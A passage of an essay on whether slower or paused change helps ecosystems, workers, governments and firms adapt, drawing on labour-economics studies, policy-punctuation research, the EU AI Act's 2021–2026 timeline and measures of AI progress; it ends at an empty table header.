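Corals would benefit from both longer gaps between heatwaves and slower warming. A damaged reef has to regrow after each heatwave, and many corals need at least five years to mature and breed, according to Scimex's *Coral recovery time cut short by warming oceans*. Warming also changes the conditions corals have to live in, and a slower trend would help them evolve to suit those conditions. Even after a long gap, the corals that return may not withstand the next decade's heat. Tracy Ainsworth of the University of New South Wales, a co-author of the network's global report, expects reefs to reorganise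 into different communities instead of returning to what they were, and says it is too early to tell whether some are adapting better than others.

### How far the comparison with societies goes

Populations evolve largely because individuals that don't fit their environment die or leave fewer offspring. We would call a bacterial population successful if it lost 99.9 percent of its members and regrew from the rest, but we wouldn't say that of a town. In the moving-optimum model, even a population that comfortably keeps pace with change lags behind the optimum, which lowers its fitness in every generation. The critical rate in biology is the rate of change beyond which a population goes extinct, so the fastest change that people would find tolerable must be far below it.

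Unlike trees and bacteria, people can see a change coming, teach what they have learned to others within the same generation, store money or food for a bad year, and choose to protect whatever is at a vulnerable stage. These abilities could shorten the pauses a society needs or remove the need for some of them. But most species have lived with fires and storms for a very long time, while a new technology may be unlike anything in a society's past. The ecological numbers, ten years for a reef and a tenth of a standard deviation, therefore don't apply to societies.

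The search for a vulnerable stage may carry over to society. Suppose surgeons need ten years of practice before they can train others. If one change drives the senior surgeons out of the profession and another drives out their trainees five years later, nobody is left to teach. If the second change came fifteen years after the first, the former trainees would already be training their successors. A country with no teachers left could recruit them from abroad, just as a burned forest can regrow from the seed of nearby forests, unless the same two changes had hit every country at once.

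## Do workers and regions recover from economic shocks, and does slower change help?

If society needs only a pause after each shock, a region that loses an industry should recover once the losses stop. For a long time, the evidence suggested that American regions recovered within about ten years.

Blanchard and Katz (1992), in *Regional Evolutions*, studied how US states had adjusted to job losses over the previous forty years. In a typical state, unemployment rose at first and returned to normal after five to seven years. Wages fell and took about ten years to recover. But the lost jobs didn't come back, and if a state's employment fell by 1 percent relative to the rest of the country, the gap widened to about 1.7 percent after four years and then settled at about 1.5 percent. Unemployment returned to normal because workers left the state.

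Blanchard and Katz measured each state against the national average, so their recovery times apply to a state that does badly while others are hiring. If a shock hit every state at once, workers could not escape it by moving to another state.

### Nine years without a new shock

In 1991 China supplied 3.1 percent of the manufactured goods that countries exported. By 2015 its share was 17.6 percent, and many American factories that made the same goods had shrunk or closed. The surge levelled off around 2010. China's manufacturing exports grew 8.4 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's between 2001 and 2010, but 0.4 points slower between 2010 and 2018. The imports kept coming, but competition stopped intensifying, so the affected areas had a pause of about nine years before the pandemic.

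In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) studied what happened during that pause by comparing local labour markets whose industries faced a lot of Chinese competition with others that faced less. American demand also affects imports, so they used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the surge caused by changes in China.

Employment in the exposed areas had not recovered by 2019. Autor and his co-authors estimated that Chinese competition had cut the share of working-age adults with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, more than half the fall in that share since 2000. For every seven manufacturing jobs lost in this way, total employment fell by about six. The damage to manufacturing kept growing for several years after the import surge levelled off, and had eased only slightly by 2019.

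Only foreign-born workers and native-born adults aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers, so there was little of the migration that mainly drove recovery in Blanchard and Katz's study. Areas with more college graduates did eventually gain more jobs than they had lost. This fits Nelson and Phelps's argument that education speeds up adjustment, though such areas may have had other advantages.

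Autor and colleagues found similar patterns after other shocks. Coal-mining areas still had unusually low employment more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980. Areas hit hardest by the Great Recession had lower employment rates ten years after it officially ended. The recession is a clearer test of what a pause can do because the original shock ended, whereas Chinese imports continued.

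### Places recovered before people did

"Recovery" can refer to a place or to the people who lived there when the shock came. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) separated the two by following individual workers through employment records from 2000 to 2019. The table compares two otherwise similar areas, one of which had one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports. The first three rows give jobs as a percentage of the area's working-age population in 2000.

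| Difference in the more exposed area, in percentage points | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age adults with a job | −1.4 | just over −1 |

The exposed areas ended up with more jobs than they would otherwise have had, but a smaller share of their adults were employed because the population had grown even faster. Most of the new jobs were in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, which tend to pay less than manufacturing. These jobs went mostly to people who had been too young to work in 2000 and to immigrants in their first American jobs.

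Most people who worked in manufacturing in 2000 didn't share in this growth. Their employment rate was about one percentage point lower by 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2019, but many had moved into worse-paid work nearby. They were also less likely than similar workers elsewhere to have taken a job in another area. Those who started in the top third of earners had nearly caught up by 2019, while those who started in the bottom two-thirds had become less likely to reach the top third.

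The two studies have different findings on population, presumably because their data and methods differ. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* found that exposed areas lost some groups of residents, while *Places versus people* found that they gained residents after 2010. Both found that the share of adults with jobs in exposed areas was still lower in 2019.

The whole net gain in jobs came after the import surge had levelled off, which fits the pause view. But the American economy was also recovering from the Great Recession in those years, and former manufacturing areas may have benefited more than others. Nobody can tell from this episode what would have happened if imports had kept surging through the recovery.

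The poor recovery of employment rates doesn't refute the pause view either, because its defenders can say that nine years was too short. But *Places versus people* gives a reason to think the necessary pause could be too long to be practical. Manufacturing shrank in the exposed areas mainly because fewer young people entered it, and less because existing workers left. If a region adjusts by replacing one generation of workers with another, recovery takes about forty years, the length of a working life, and no government could put off every major change for that long.

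### Damage that grew after the reform had ended

Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, studied Brazilian regions after the country cut its tariffs in the early 1990s. Formal employment and earnings fell in regions whose industries lost a lot of protection, relative to regions whose industries lost less. The effect on earnings was three times as large after twenty years as after ten, whereas in the linear model of adaptation, the lag starts to shrink as soon as change stops.

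Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found evidence that the regional decline set off by the tariff cuts continued after the cuts ended partly because businesses responded slowly. A company may keep using a factory after a tariff cut but stop replacing its machines. As it shrinks, its suppliers and customers lose business, which makes the region less attractive to other companies. Ending the cuts therefore did not give the regions a pause from the effects of the first shock.

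*Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, an earlier version of Dix-Carneiro and Kovak's study, reports no noticeable change in the working-age population of the harder-hit regions. Many people went without work for years and eventually found jobs in the informal sector, outside the official employment system. Counting any job as recovery would suggest that they had adapted, even though formal employment and earnings were still getting worse.

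After a ten-year pause, a government would have seen only a third of the eventual loss in relative earnings, and it might well have judged the regions ready for another shock.

### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In the early 1900s, operators connected telephone calls by hand, and this was among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US network, city by city. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the differences in timing to estimate how automation affected women's employment.

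When a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent, according to *Automation and the Plight of Young Workers*, an earlier draft. Those jobs had made up about 2 percent of young women's employment. Yet young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those who came before them. More of them became secretaries or clerks, or took lower-skilled service jobs.

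The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross linked individuals between censuses and found that a decade later these women were more likely to have a lower-paid job or no job. AT&T had talked of retraining them, but Feigenbaum wrote in Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation* that very few still worked in the telephone industry in other roles.

AT&T took nearly a century to automate its telephone operators' work completely because so much of its business had grown up around them, as Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. The change was slow nationally, but for an operator whose exchange switched to dial, it was as sudden as enclosure had been for a village that lost its fields.

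Automation that is slow enough within each workplace need not put anyone out of work. If 2 percent of the people in an occupation retire each year, employers can shrink it by 2 percent a year by not replacing them, and the occupation will halve in about 34 years without dismissals. This requires limiting the rate of change to the pace of retirement, but it doesn't require pauses. Young people who would once have entered the occupation must also find something else to do, as the young women of the 1920s and 1930s did.

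### How slower change could spare displaced workers

Most changes are too fast for retirement alone to absorb, so some workers have to move. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) uses a model to examine when slowing change for their sake would be worthwhile.

The model divides the economy into islands, each standing for a type of job or part of an industry. At first everyone earns the same. Then a new technology or a foreign exporter becomes able to do the work of some islands, at a cost that falls over time. Workers on those islands can't earn more than it costs to replace them, so their wages fall with that cost. Wages on the other islands rise.

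If workers could change islands freely, nobody would suffer for long. But finding a job or learning a skill takes time, so each worker on a disrupted island has only a small chance, α, of leaving in any year. After t years, a share e^(−αt) of them remains. In the long run, everyone leaves and earns more than before, but those still waiting to leave when wages drop are harmed.

Slower change gives workers time to leave before their pay has fallen far. Suppose pay in a job eventually falls by 30 percent, and anyone who leaves finds work at the old pay. The table shows the average worker's total loss, in years of full pay, if workers leave at a rate of 5 or 20 percent a year.

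| How the pay cut arrives | Average loss if 5% leave per year | Average loss if 20% leave per year |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, today | 6.0 years | 1.5 years |
| Evenly over 20 years | 3.8 years | 0.4 years |
| In four equal steps, five years apart, from year 2.5 | 3.8 years | 0.4 years |
| All at once, after ten years' notice | 3.6 years | 0.2 years |

Spreading the cut over twenty years saves 2.2 years' pay for workers who move slowly and 1.1 years' pay for those who move fast. The five-year pauses between the steps save nothing extra, because a worker in this calculation is just as likely to leave in a year when pay is falling as in a year when it isn't. The loss depends on how many people have left by the time each cut arrives.

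### A temporary tax

A government can tax the use of a machine, though it can't easily control the machine's cost. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a tax on the machine or the import makes replacing workers more expensive, which supports the wages of everyone still on the island. The government shares the revenue equally among all households.

The best tax is high at first and then falls to zero, because it helps only the workers who haven't left yet. It should be higher if the technology lowers wages a lot, and if workers who lose income have no good way to borrow or to share the risk of being stuck for a long time.

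Lehr and Restrepo estimated how easily workers move to other work by measuring how much of a shock's damage they failed to escape. For example, the incomes of people who had routine jobs in 1985, such as clerks and production workers, grew 16 percent less by 2007 than those of comparable workers. That was about 70 percent of the fall in relative pay in those jobs, which suggests that few had moved to something better. Lehr and Restrepo applied their model to routine jobs, Chinese imports and Colombia's 1990 trade reform. They express gains and losses as equivalent changes in consumption.

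| | Chinese imports | Routine jobs | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted workers, as a share of the workforce | 1.6% | 28% | 3.4% |
| Rate at which they move, per year | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3% |
| Their loss without a slower path | 9.5–12% | 1–3% | 10–12% |
| Improvement for them under the best path | 1–3 points | 2–4 points | 1–2 points |
| Cost of that path to everyone else | 0.01–0.05 points | 1–2 points | 0.1–0.2 points |

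In the model, 2 percent of workers also retire each year, and their successors start on islands that the technology hasn't disrupted. Even so, at the rate estimated for Chinese imports, it takes about 18 years for half of the workers originally in disrupted jobs to move or retire.

In the model, the best tax on Chinese imports was 5 to 10 percent during the 1990s. The best tax on machines that replaced routine work was 7.5 to 10 percent between 1985 and 1995, though some versions of the model called for about 15 percent at the start. The tax on machines turned displaced workers' losses into a small gain, but workers displaced by imports still lost most of what they would have lost without a tax. In the table's figures, the import tax gained these workers roughly as much as it cost everyone else in total. It was still worthwhile in the model because money is worth more to people whose incomes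 have fallen.

Colombia's government cut average effective tariffs by 45 percentage points between 1990 and 1992. Lehr and Restrepo calculated that it should have cut them more slowly, and that such a swift reform would have been right only if workers could move at about 20 percent a year, nearly seven times the estimated rate. But their best path still started with a large immediate cut, to between 6 and 14 percent above the final level, and then lowered tariffs the rest of the way over decades.

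Nobody has observed these slower paths. Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to what happened under fast change, then calculated what slower change would have done. They had no reliable data on how far displaced workers had cut their spending, so they ran several versions with different assumptions about borrowing and risk.

Lehr and Restrepo's model may understate the benefit of slower change because it leaves out congestion. In the model, a worker's chance of moving does not depend on how many others are looking for work, whereas in the invented region a sudden shock also meant a longer queue. Lehr and Restrepo acknowledged that limits on how many people can retrain at once would be another important reason for gradual change.

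### Slower use or slower invention

Lehr and Restrepo found that a temporary tax was a good idea, but that slower invention reduced welfare. When they halved the speed at which the technology improved, without any tax, average welfare fell by 0.42 percent in the case of routine jobs and 0.05 percent in the case of Chinese imports.

A small tax on a machine delays only the uses that would have saved very little money, so the economy loses almost nothing. The government can also hand out the revenue. If slower invention leaves the machine worse, every use of it costs more, including the most valuable ones, and there is no revenue to share. In theory, slower invention could still be the better option if displaced workers suffer badly enough, but it wasn't in either of these cases.

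There would be no reason to slow change if the government could identify the people who lost out and pay them directly, but in practice this is hard. The United States has a programme for workers displaced by trade, but its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings that workers lost to import competition, according to earlier research that Lehr and Restrepo cite.

Their tax gives up some output in exchange for a gentler transition. The economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argued in *Inefficient Automation* that slower automation can be more efficient as well as fairer. In their model, displaced workers need time to find new jobs and can't borrow enough to get by in the meantime. Companies then automate too fast because they use the wrong discount factor to weigh present costs against future savings, as Lehr and Restrepo summarise the argument. A worker with no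 income and no credit would give up a lot of money in ten years for a little now, but companies don't account for this when they decide to automate.

Beraja and Zorzi's argument implies that a government might want to slow automation even if it cared only about efficiency. Better access to credit would weaken their case, and better-targeted payments would weaken Lehr and Restrepo's. Both models support slowing the transition, but neither requires giving up the technology permanently.

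### Weaker incentives and reversible reforms

Protecting wages in a declining job also weakens the incentive to leave. Lehr and Restrepo tested this by letting workers in their model choose how hard to try to move, in versions where the original tax would reduce that effort by 10, 20 or 50 percent. The best policy still started with a tax, because few workers could expect to leave in the first years however hard they tried. But the tax had to end sooner, and in some versions it became a subsidy for automation by 2020, to reward people for having moved.

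This is a good reason for the government to announce an end date, but workers have to believe it. Workers who expect a tax to be extended have little reason to retrain, and if few of them retrain, the pressure to extend it grows.

The politics of reform may also favour speed. Colombia planned to cut its tariffs gradually but sped up, partly because a slow reform might not have convinced companies to reorganise, and partly because a change in the political climate could have stopped the reform halfway. Lehr and Restrepo reported these concerns but didn't include them in their model, so their conclusion that the reform was too fast assumes that a slower one would have been completed. If there had been a substantial risk of reversal, the fast reform might have been the better choice.

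The risk of reversal is probably smaller for technology than for tariffs. A new government can restore a tariff by decree, but companies that have learned to do without telephone operators will still know how. For technology, the more likely danger is that a temporary tax becomes permanent.

### A smoother path or a pause?

A series of pauses between shocks is not the best policy in any of these models. The closest policy is an initial delay, in the versions of Lehr and Restrepo's model in which workers can save. There it is best to hold back the technology or the imports almost completely for four or five years and then let them in gradually. Workers use the delay to build up savings and look for other jobs before the shock, whereas pauses are meant to give them time to recover after one.

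Each model contains only one shock, so the results could hardly have supported pauses between shocks. A worker who moves to another island is permanently safe there. Workers also move in a single step, so a second technology can't make half-finished training obsolete. If retraining takes two uninterrupted years, as it does at the invented region's college, pauses could matter as much as the overall pace. Lehr and Restrepo's results are therefore good support for spreading out a single large change, but they don't show how to space several.

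The studies of real workers don't settle this either, because none of them compares places that went through the same total change, some in bursts and some steadily.

### When automation removes the training jobs

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) describes how automation could permanently reduce the capacity to adapt, unlike the temporary reductions discussed so far.

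In their model, people work for two periods. They can take a traditional job, which needs no experience, or start as a junior in a modern industry and become a better-paid senior later. Only former juniors can do senior work. Then a machine that does junior work becomes available.

Suppose a junior earns 40 and a senior 60, and people value later pay at two-thirds of its amount because they have to wait for it. The career is then worth 40 + 40 = 80. If the machine costs 10 percent less than a junior, junior pay has to fall to 36. Senior pay rises to about 64, because cheaper junior work makes each senior more productive. Total pay over the career hardly changes, but more of it comes late, so its value falls to about 79. Fewer young people choose the career, and a generation later there are fewer experienced workers.

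But in this example, the career becomes more attractive than before once the machine costs about 40 percent less than a junior. At 75 percent less, the career is worth about 111. Asriyan and colleagues proved that automating junior work lowers long-run output when the savings are small, because losing experienced workers then outweighs the productivity gain.

The benefits come early here, whereas in Lehr and Restrepo and in Beraja and Zorzi the disruption comes first. People who are already senior when the machine arrives get the higher pay without ever having earned the lower junior wage. Later generations bear the losses, so an observer could mistake the first twenty years for a success.

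Asriyan and colleagues tested the idea on industrial robots in the United States, which took over junior tasks more than senior ones. Industries in which robots mainly did junior work lost more jobs than other industries, their workforces grew older, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. In the model, robots with realistic cost savings still raised total output, but so many people left the labour force that the gain in GDP almost disappeared. The estimates cover only robots, so they don't show whether AI has the same effect on entry-level office work.

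If experienced workers are the people who train others and work out how to use new tools, a shortage of them would also make later changes harder to absorb. After telephone operators lost their jobs, employment held up because new generations replaced older ones in the workforce, and that process depends on young people having somewhere to learn.

Gradual change might make this problem worse. If the cost of a machine falls slowly, the economy could spend many years in the range where the machine is cheap enough to replace juniors but not cheap enough to make up for the lost experience. It might do better to pause until the machine is much cheaper and then adopt it quickly. But Asriyan and colleagues also proved that any policy that prevents the fall in output leaves some workers worse off. Here, that would include the senior workers at the time, who would miss out on higher pay.

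## Do governments and organisations adapt steadily or in bursts?

Lehr and Restrepo's temporary tax should be highest at the start, so legislatures would have to act as soon as a technology begins to displace workers, which they seldom do. Political scientists have found that governments tend to leave a policy almost unchanged for years and then change it a great deal at once. According to the best-known explanation, this can happen even when the underlying problem develops steadily.

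### Why steady pressure can produce sudden laws

From the late 1950s, many scholars thought that governments changed policy in small steps, a theory called incrementalism. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, worked out what this theory implies for budgets. If P is the money a programme gets in year t, then

P(t) = P(t − 1) + e

where e is an adjustment that reflects many separate causes. A sum of many independent influences tends to follow a bell curve, so yearly budget changes should follow one too. If all budgets grow with the economy, the centre of the curve moves but its shape stays the same.

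Jones and Baumgartner pooled the yearly inflation-adjusted changes in US federal spending authority for each programme from 1947 to 2003. The typical programme grew by about 4 percent a year, but far more changes were tiny, more were enormous, and fewer were in between than in a bell curve. They cited the same pattern in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and Texas school districts. In Denmark, the median programme's budget rose by 1.4 percent between 1985 and 1986, while energy and environment lost more than 20 percent, and foreign affairs and justice gained 13 percent (Breunig 2006).

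Jones and Baumgartner's explanation begins with attention. Officials receive far more information than they can use, so they watch one or two indicators and ignore the rest. The gap between policy and reality grows until something forces officials to notice the neglected facts. For example, plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq was available before the photographs of abuse came out, but policymakers treated it as irrelevant.

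Jones and Baumgartner illustrated the idea with a simulation. They drew 10,000 random values for each of five indicators, none of which followed a bell curve. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. When an imaginary government gave all five indicators equal weight, its decisions had a kurtosis of 2.94. When it gave one indicator 80 percent of the weight, the kurtosis was 5.65.

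Political rules add to the effect. Opponents can use each stage of lawmaking to block a change, so a weak signal often produces no response. A strong signal overcomes this resistance, and politicians who join the winning side may then push for more than the signal justified. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compared several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In all three countries, the resistance was greater at later stages of the policy process.

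The budget data are good evidence that governments act in bursts, but weaker evidence about why. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* objects that the usual test assumes pressures on government are equally variable in every period, whereas measures of those pressures, such as public opinion, vary more in some periods than others. The objection is serious because a government that responds in exact proportion to pressures would still produce a kurtosis of almost 13 if those pressures followed a bell curve each year but were four times as large as usual in one year in ten. Some of the bursts may therefore come from wars and recessions rather than neglect.

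### A government that waits

The models of steady adjustment assume that society adapts continuously, so they need changing if Jones and Baumgartner are even partly right. A government might instead do nothing until the adaptation lag reaches 10 units, then pass a reform that removes all of it. If conditions move by one unit a year, it would pass a reform every ten years, and the lag would average 5 units.

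Halving the pace of change would halve the lag in the linear model of adaptation. Here, the government instead waits twenty years before each reform, and the lag still averages 5 units and peaks at 10. People have fewer reforms to get used to, but their laws are just as out of date. Slower change does help once the government starts work on a reform, because less changes before it finishes. If a reform takes three years to write, the lag peaks at 13 units at the original pace and at 11.5 at half that pace.

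A pause could prevent the government from catching up. If change stops when the lag is 8 units, the lag never reaches the level at which the government would act, so it stays at 8. In the linear model, by contrast, a fifth of the lag closes each year, so ten years without change would reduce it to about one unit.

This is an objection to both the rate view and the pause view, since both assume that people use the time they gain. Real governments are less passive than this one, and civil servants and courts adjust many rules without waiting for a crisis. But anyone who wants to slow or pause a technology so that the law can catch up needs some reason to think legislators will keep working after the pressure eases.

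### Disasters that open the way for a law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect legislation. He called them *focusing events* because they are sudden, uncommon and harmful, and the public and officials learn of them at about the same time. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

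Birkland found that a disaster affects policy more when an organised group has proposals ready. Scientists and engineers had long pressed for earthquake safety and could use each new earthquake to argue for it. No comparable group pressed for hurricane safety in the period he studied, and hurricanes led to more talk about relief than prevention.

On this account, experts develop proposals during quiet periods, and a disaster leads politicians to adopt one. If disasters come too close together, experts have no time to draft anything new. Pauses are therefore useful, but only if another shock follows, because without one the proposals are not adopted.

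However, many disasters lead to hearings but no law, and politicians in a hurry can easily write laws that address the last disaster rather than the next one, much as New Orleans built levees to hold back the last flood. Political leaders also take up one topic at a time, as Jones and Baumgartner point out, so a technology that disrupts schools, courts and hospitals in the same year may get a serious response in only one of them.

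### Change too slow to notice

Gradual change may never produce a focusing event. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and Lehner, 2019) studied this using Twitter posts about the weather. It sampled 2.18 billion posts with known locations from March 2014 to November 2016, according to UC Davis. People often posted about temperatures that were unusual for the place and time of year, but they soon stopped if the same weather recurred each year. People's idea of normal seemed to come from the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

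People might stop commenting on hot weather because they have adapted to it, for example by buying air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of the posts. Even after people stopped commenting on unusual temperatures, those temperatures still made their posts more negative, so they had come to regard the weather as normal without becoming any more comfortable in it.

If people compare today with about five years ago, the change they notice is five times the yearly rate, however long the change has been going on. In a place that warms by 0.03 °C a year, the temperature rises by 3 °C in a century, but at any moment it seems only 0.15 °C warmer than normal. Similarly, in Moore and colleagues' climate projections, warming measured against this moving baseline was hard to distinguish from zero throughout the twenty-first century.

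Suppose voters demand action only when they notice a difference of half a degree. Warming of 0.1 °C a year or less would then never provoke them, so change can be too slow for such a society as well as too fast.

Posts about the weather are weak evidence of how people vote, though, and governments don't have to rely on memory. Weather station records go back more than a century, and countries have passed climate laws even though nobody can feel a trend of a few hundredths of a degree a year. The equivalent for technology would be regular statistics, such as the number of trainees each profession takes on, compared with a fixed year rather than the previous one.

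### The rhythm of change in companies

Researchers can compare many companies that change at different speeds, which is much harder to do with countries. In *Pace, rhythm and scope*, Vermeulen and Barkema (2002) followed Dutch companies as they expanded abroad. They argued that a company can absorb only so much expansion at a time. As they predicted, companies profited less from foreign expansion if they expanded quickly, irregularly, or across many countries and products. The paper measured irregularity by kurtosis, the statistic Jones and Baumgartner used for government decisions.

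Vermeulen and Barkema separated speed from irregularity, so their study comes closer than most to a fair test of spacing. Two companies might each open twenty foreign subsidiaries in ten years, one opening two every year and the other opening ten in the first year and ten in the sixth. By Vermeulen and Barkema's results, the second should profit less from the expansion. As in the imaginary fishery, its two four-year pauses don't make up for the size of its bursts.

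A study of 67 European insurance companies gives more support for pauses. In *Move to the Beat*, Klarner and Raisch (2013) found that companies did better in the long run if they alternated regularly between change and stability than if they changed at irregular intervals. How often a company changed and how regularly it did so had separate effects.

Companies that changed at a regular pace did better in both studies, perhaps because managers and staff can plan for regular change. But the companies in these studies didn't choose their pace at random. A badly run company may reorganise irregularly because it is already losing money, in which case the irregular changes are a result of its trouble, not the cause. Companies also have much more control over when they open a subsidiary than societies have over when an invention arrives.

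In 1993, the organisation researchers Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett published an analysis of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. When a newspaper made a major change, its risk of failure rose immediately and then declined over time. The researchers described this as resetting a clock, because a changed organisation becomes vulnerable again, like a new one.

Whether this supports pauses depends on how a second change affects the risk left over from the first. Suppose a change adds 10 percentage points to a newspaper's yearly risk of closing, and this extra risk halves every two years. If a second change resets the extra risk to 10 points, two changes a year apart will eventually close about 31 percent of newspapers, compared with 43 percent if they are ten years apart. In that case, it is safer to have the changes close together. If the second change instead adds its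 own 10 points to whatever remains from the first, about 44 percent close regardless of the spacing. A pause saves newspapers only if two overlapping changes do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett also found that a newspaper that had just made a change was more likely to make another of the same kind, and that this tendency faded with time too. Newspapers were therefore most likely to change again when they were most at risk of failing. If other organisations behave the same way, they won't pause of their own accord.

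### The EU AI Act, from 2021 to 2026

Technology overtook the European Union's AI Act while legislators were still writing it. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 grouped AI systems by the risk of their uses, banning a few practices and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applications. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. ChatGPT came out 19 months later and brought these models to wide attention.

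The table is based on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and on the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks Europe's standards bodies for technical standards by April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with a new chapter on general-purpose models |
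| February 2025 | The first bans start to apply |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models start to apply; the standards bodies miss a second deadline |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk rules |
| July 2026 | The postponement becomes law, six days before most of those rules were due to apply |
| August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules start to apply |
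| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard comes out, on quality management |
| December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material starts to apply |
| December 2027 | High-risk rules are due to apply to uses such as recruitment and exam scoring |
| August 2028 | High-risk rules are due to apply to AI built into regulated products |

After ChatGPT's release, the legislators kept most of their work instead of starting again. They added a chapter on general-purpose models and left the risk categories in place. They could do this because the original rules concerned what people use AI for. A CV-sorting program can discriminate whether or not it runs on a language model, so the requirements for it remained relevant. This design protected the unfinished law from disruption, as Hora's stable units protected his unfinished watches. The final Act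 came out less than twenty months after ChatGPT, which would have been quick even for a law that needed no revision.

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the 2026 amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The eight bans from 2025 remain, and the European Commission's *AI Act* lists the ban on sexual images as the ninth. The European Union justified the new ban by pointing to developments in technology and society since the Act's adoption, including the spread of "nudification" apps. Legislators therefore updated the Act within two years without changing its basic design.

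The amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component, so some companies probably wasted work preparing for requirements that will no longer apply to them. The amendments also moved AI in machinery under separate machinery rules, and the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements under those rules by August 2028.

The larger loss was time, 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 for regulated products. The amending law attributes the delay to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities, and doesn't mention new technology making existing work obsolete. The delay therefore looks more like the backlog at the overloaded safety office than the college's repeated restarts of its course. More staff, or an earlier request for standards, might have shortened it. Faster-moving technology may still have made the standards harder to write, but we can't tell how much from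 the dates alone.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Whether that time is useful depends on what officials do with it. The Commission extended the standards bodies' deadline in June 2025, but the bodies missed the new one too. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had come out, and the Commission had not asked for any on general-purpose models.

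The postponement also paused only the rules, while companies kept releasing AI systems, so the adaptation lag could grow during the delay. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new deadline is generally exempt from the requirements unless its design later changes significantly, so each extra month exempts more systems. A pause in the technology would have given the standards bodies time without adding to the exempt systems, though by the logic of the government that waits, it might also have made them work less urgently.

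### Perez and the rebuilding of institutions

The economist Carlota Perez argued in 2002 that whole societies adapt in bursts. She identified five technological revolutions since the 1770s, driven in turn by mechanised cotton, steam railways, steel and electricity, cars and mass production, and computers. In her account, investors pour money into the new technology during the first few decades of each revolution, while old industries decline and inequality grows. A financial crash follows. Governments then rebuild institutions to suit the technology, and its benefits spread widely only after that, in what she called a golden age.

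Her clearest case is mass production. The crash of 1929 led to the Depression, during which the United States introduced bank regulation, social security and stronger rights for unions. After the Second World War, a large middle class could afford the cars and refrigerators that manufacturers had learned to make cheaply decades earlier.

Perez called the interval between the crash and the golden age the *turning point*. The investment boom stops then, but the technology may keep advancing, so the turning point doesn't clearly support the pause view. The economic historian Alexander Field has argued that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the century in the United States. If he is right, Americans rebuilt their institutions while technology was advancing unusually fast. The crash may have mattered mainly because it discredited the old arrangements and made reform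 politically possible, as the oil spill in Alaska did on a smaller scale.

Her account is also hard to test. Five revolutions are a small sample, and historians can disagree about when each began and ended. The post-war boom had other causes too, including reconstruction and American military spending. Perez dated the turning point of the computer revolution from the collapse of internet shares in 2000, and after the financial crisis of 2008 she treated both crashes as part of that turning point. More than a decade later, she was still urging governments to bring about the golden age. If a turning point can last a few years in one revolution and more than twenty in another, governments can't use her theory to work out how long their institutions need to adapt.

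## Does AI reach society as separate shocks or as a steady stream?

ChatGPT shocked the legislators drafting the EU AI Act, but it was a much smaller step for researchers, who had watched language models improve for years. Whether AI arrives in shocks depends on which events we time, and at least four are worth timing. The *capability clock* marks when any model can first do a task. The *release clock* marks when the public can use such a model, and the *adoption clock* marks when people rely on it. The *response clock* marks when laws, schools, security teams and other institutions have adapted.

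Suppose a company's translation model improves by 1 percent a week. The company releases a new version once a year, so the public sees no progress for twelve months and then a 68 percent improvement in one day. One law firm in twenty starts using the model each year, which is gradual for the profession but sudden for the translators at each firm. The courts refuse machine translations until the sixth year and then accept them all at once. Capability and adoption across the profession therefore change steadily, while public releases and court acceptance come in jumps.

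A government can also start responding to a model before the public can use it. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the news prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper.

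### Is capability improving at a steady rate?

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The table gives ARC Prize's scores for leading models in two test setups. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning.

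| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
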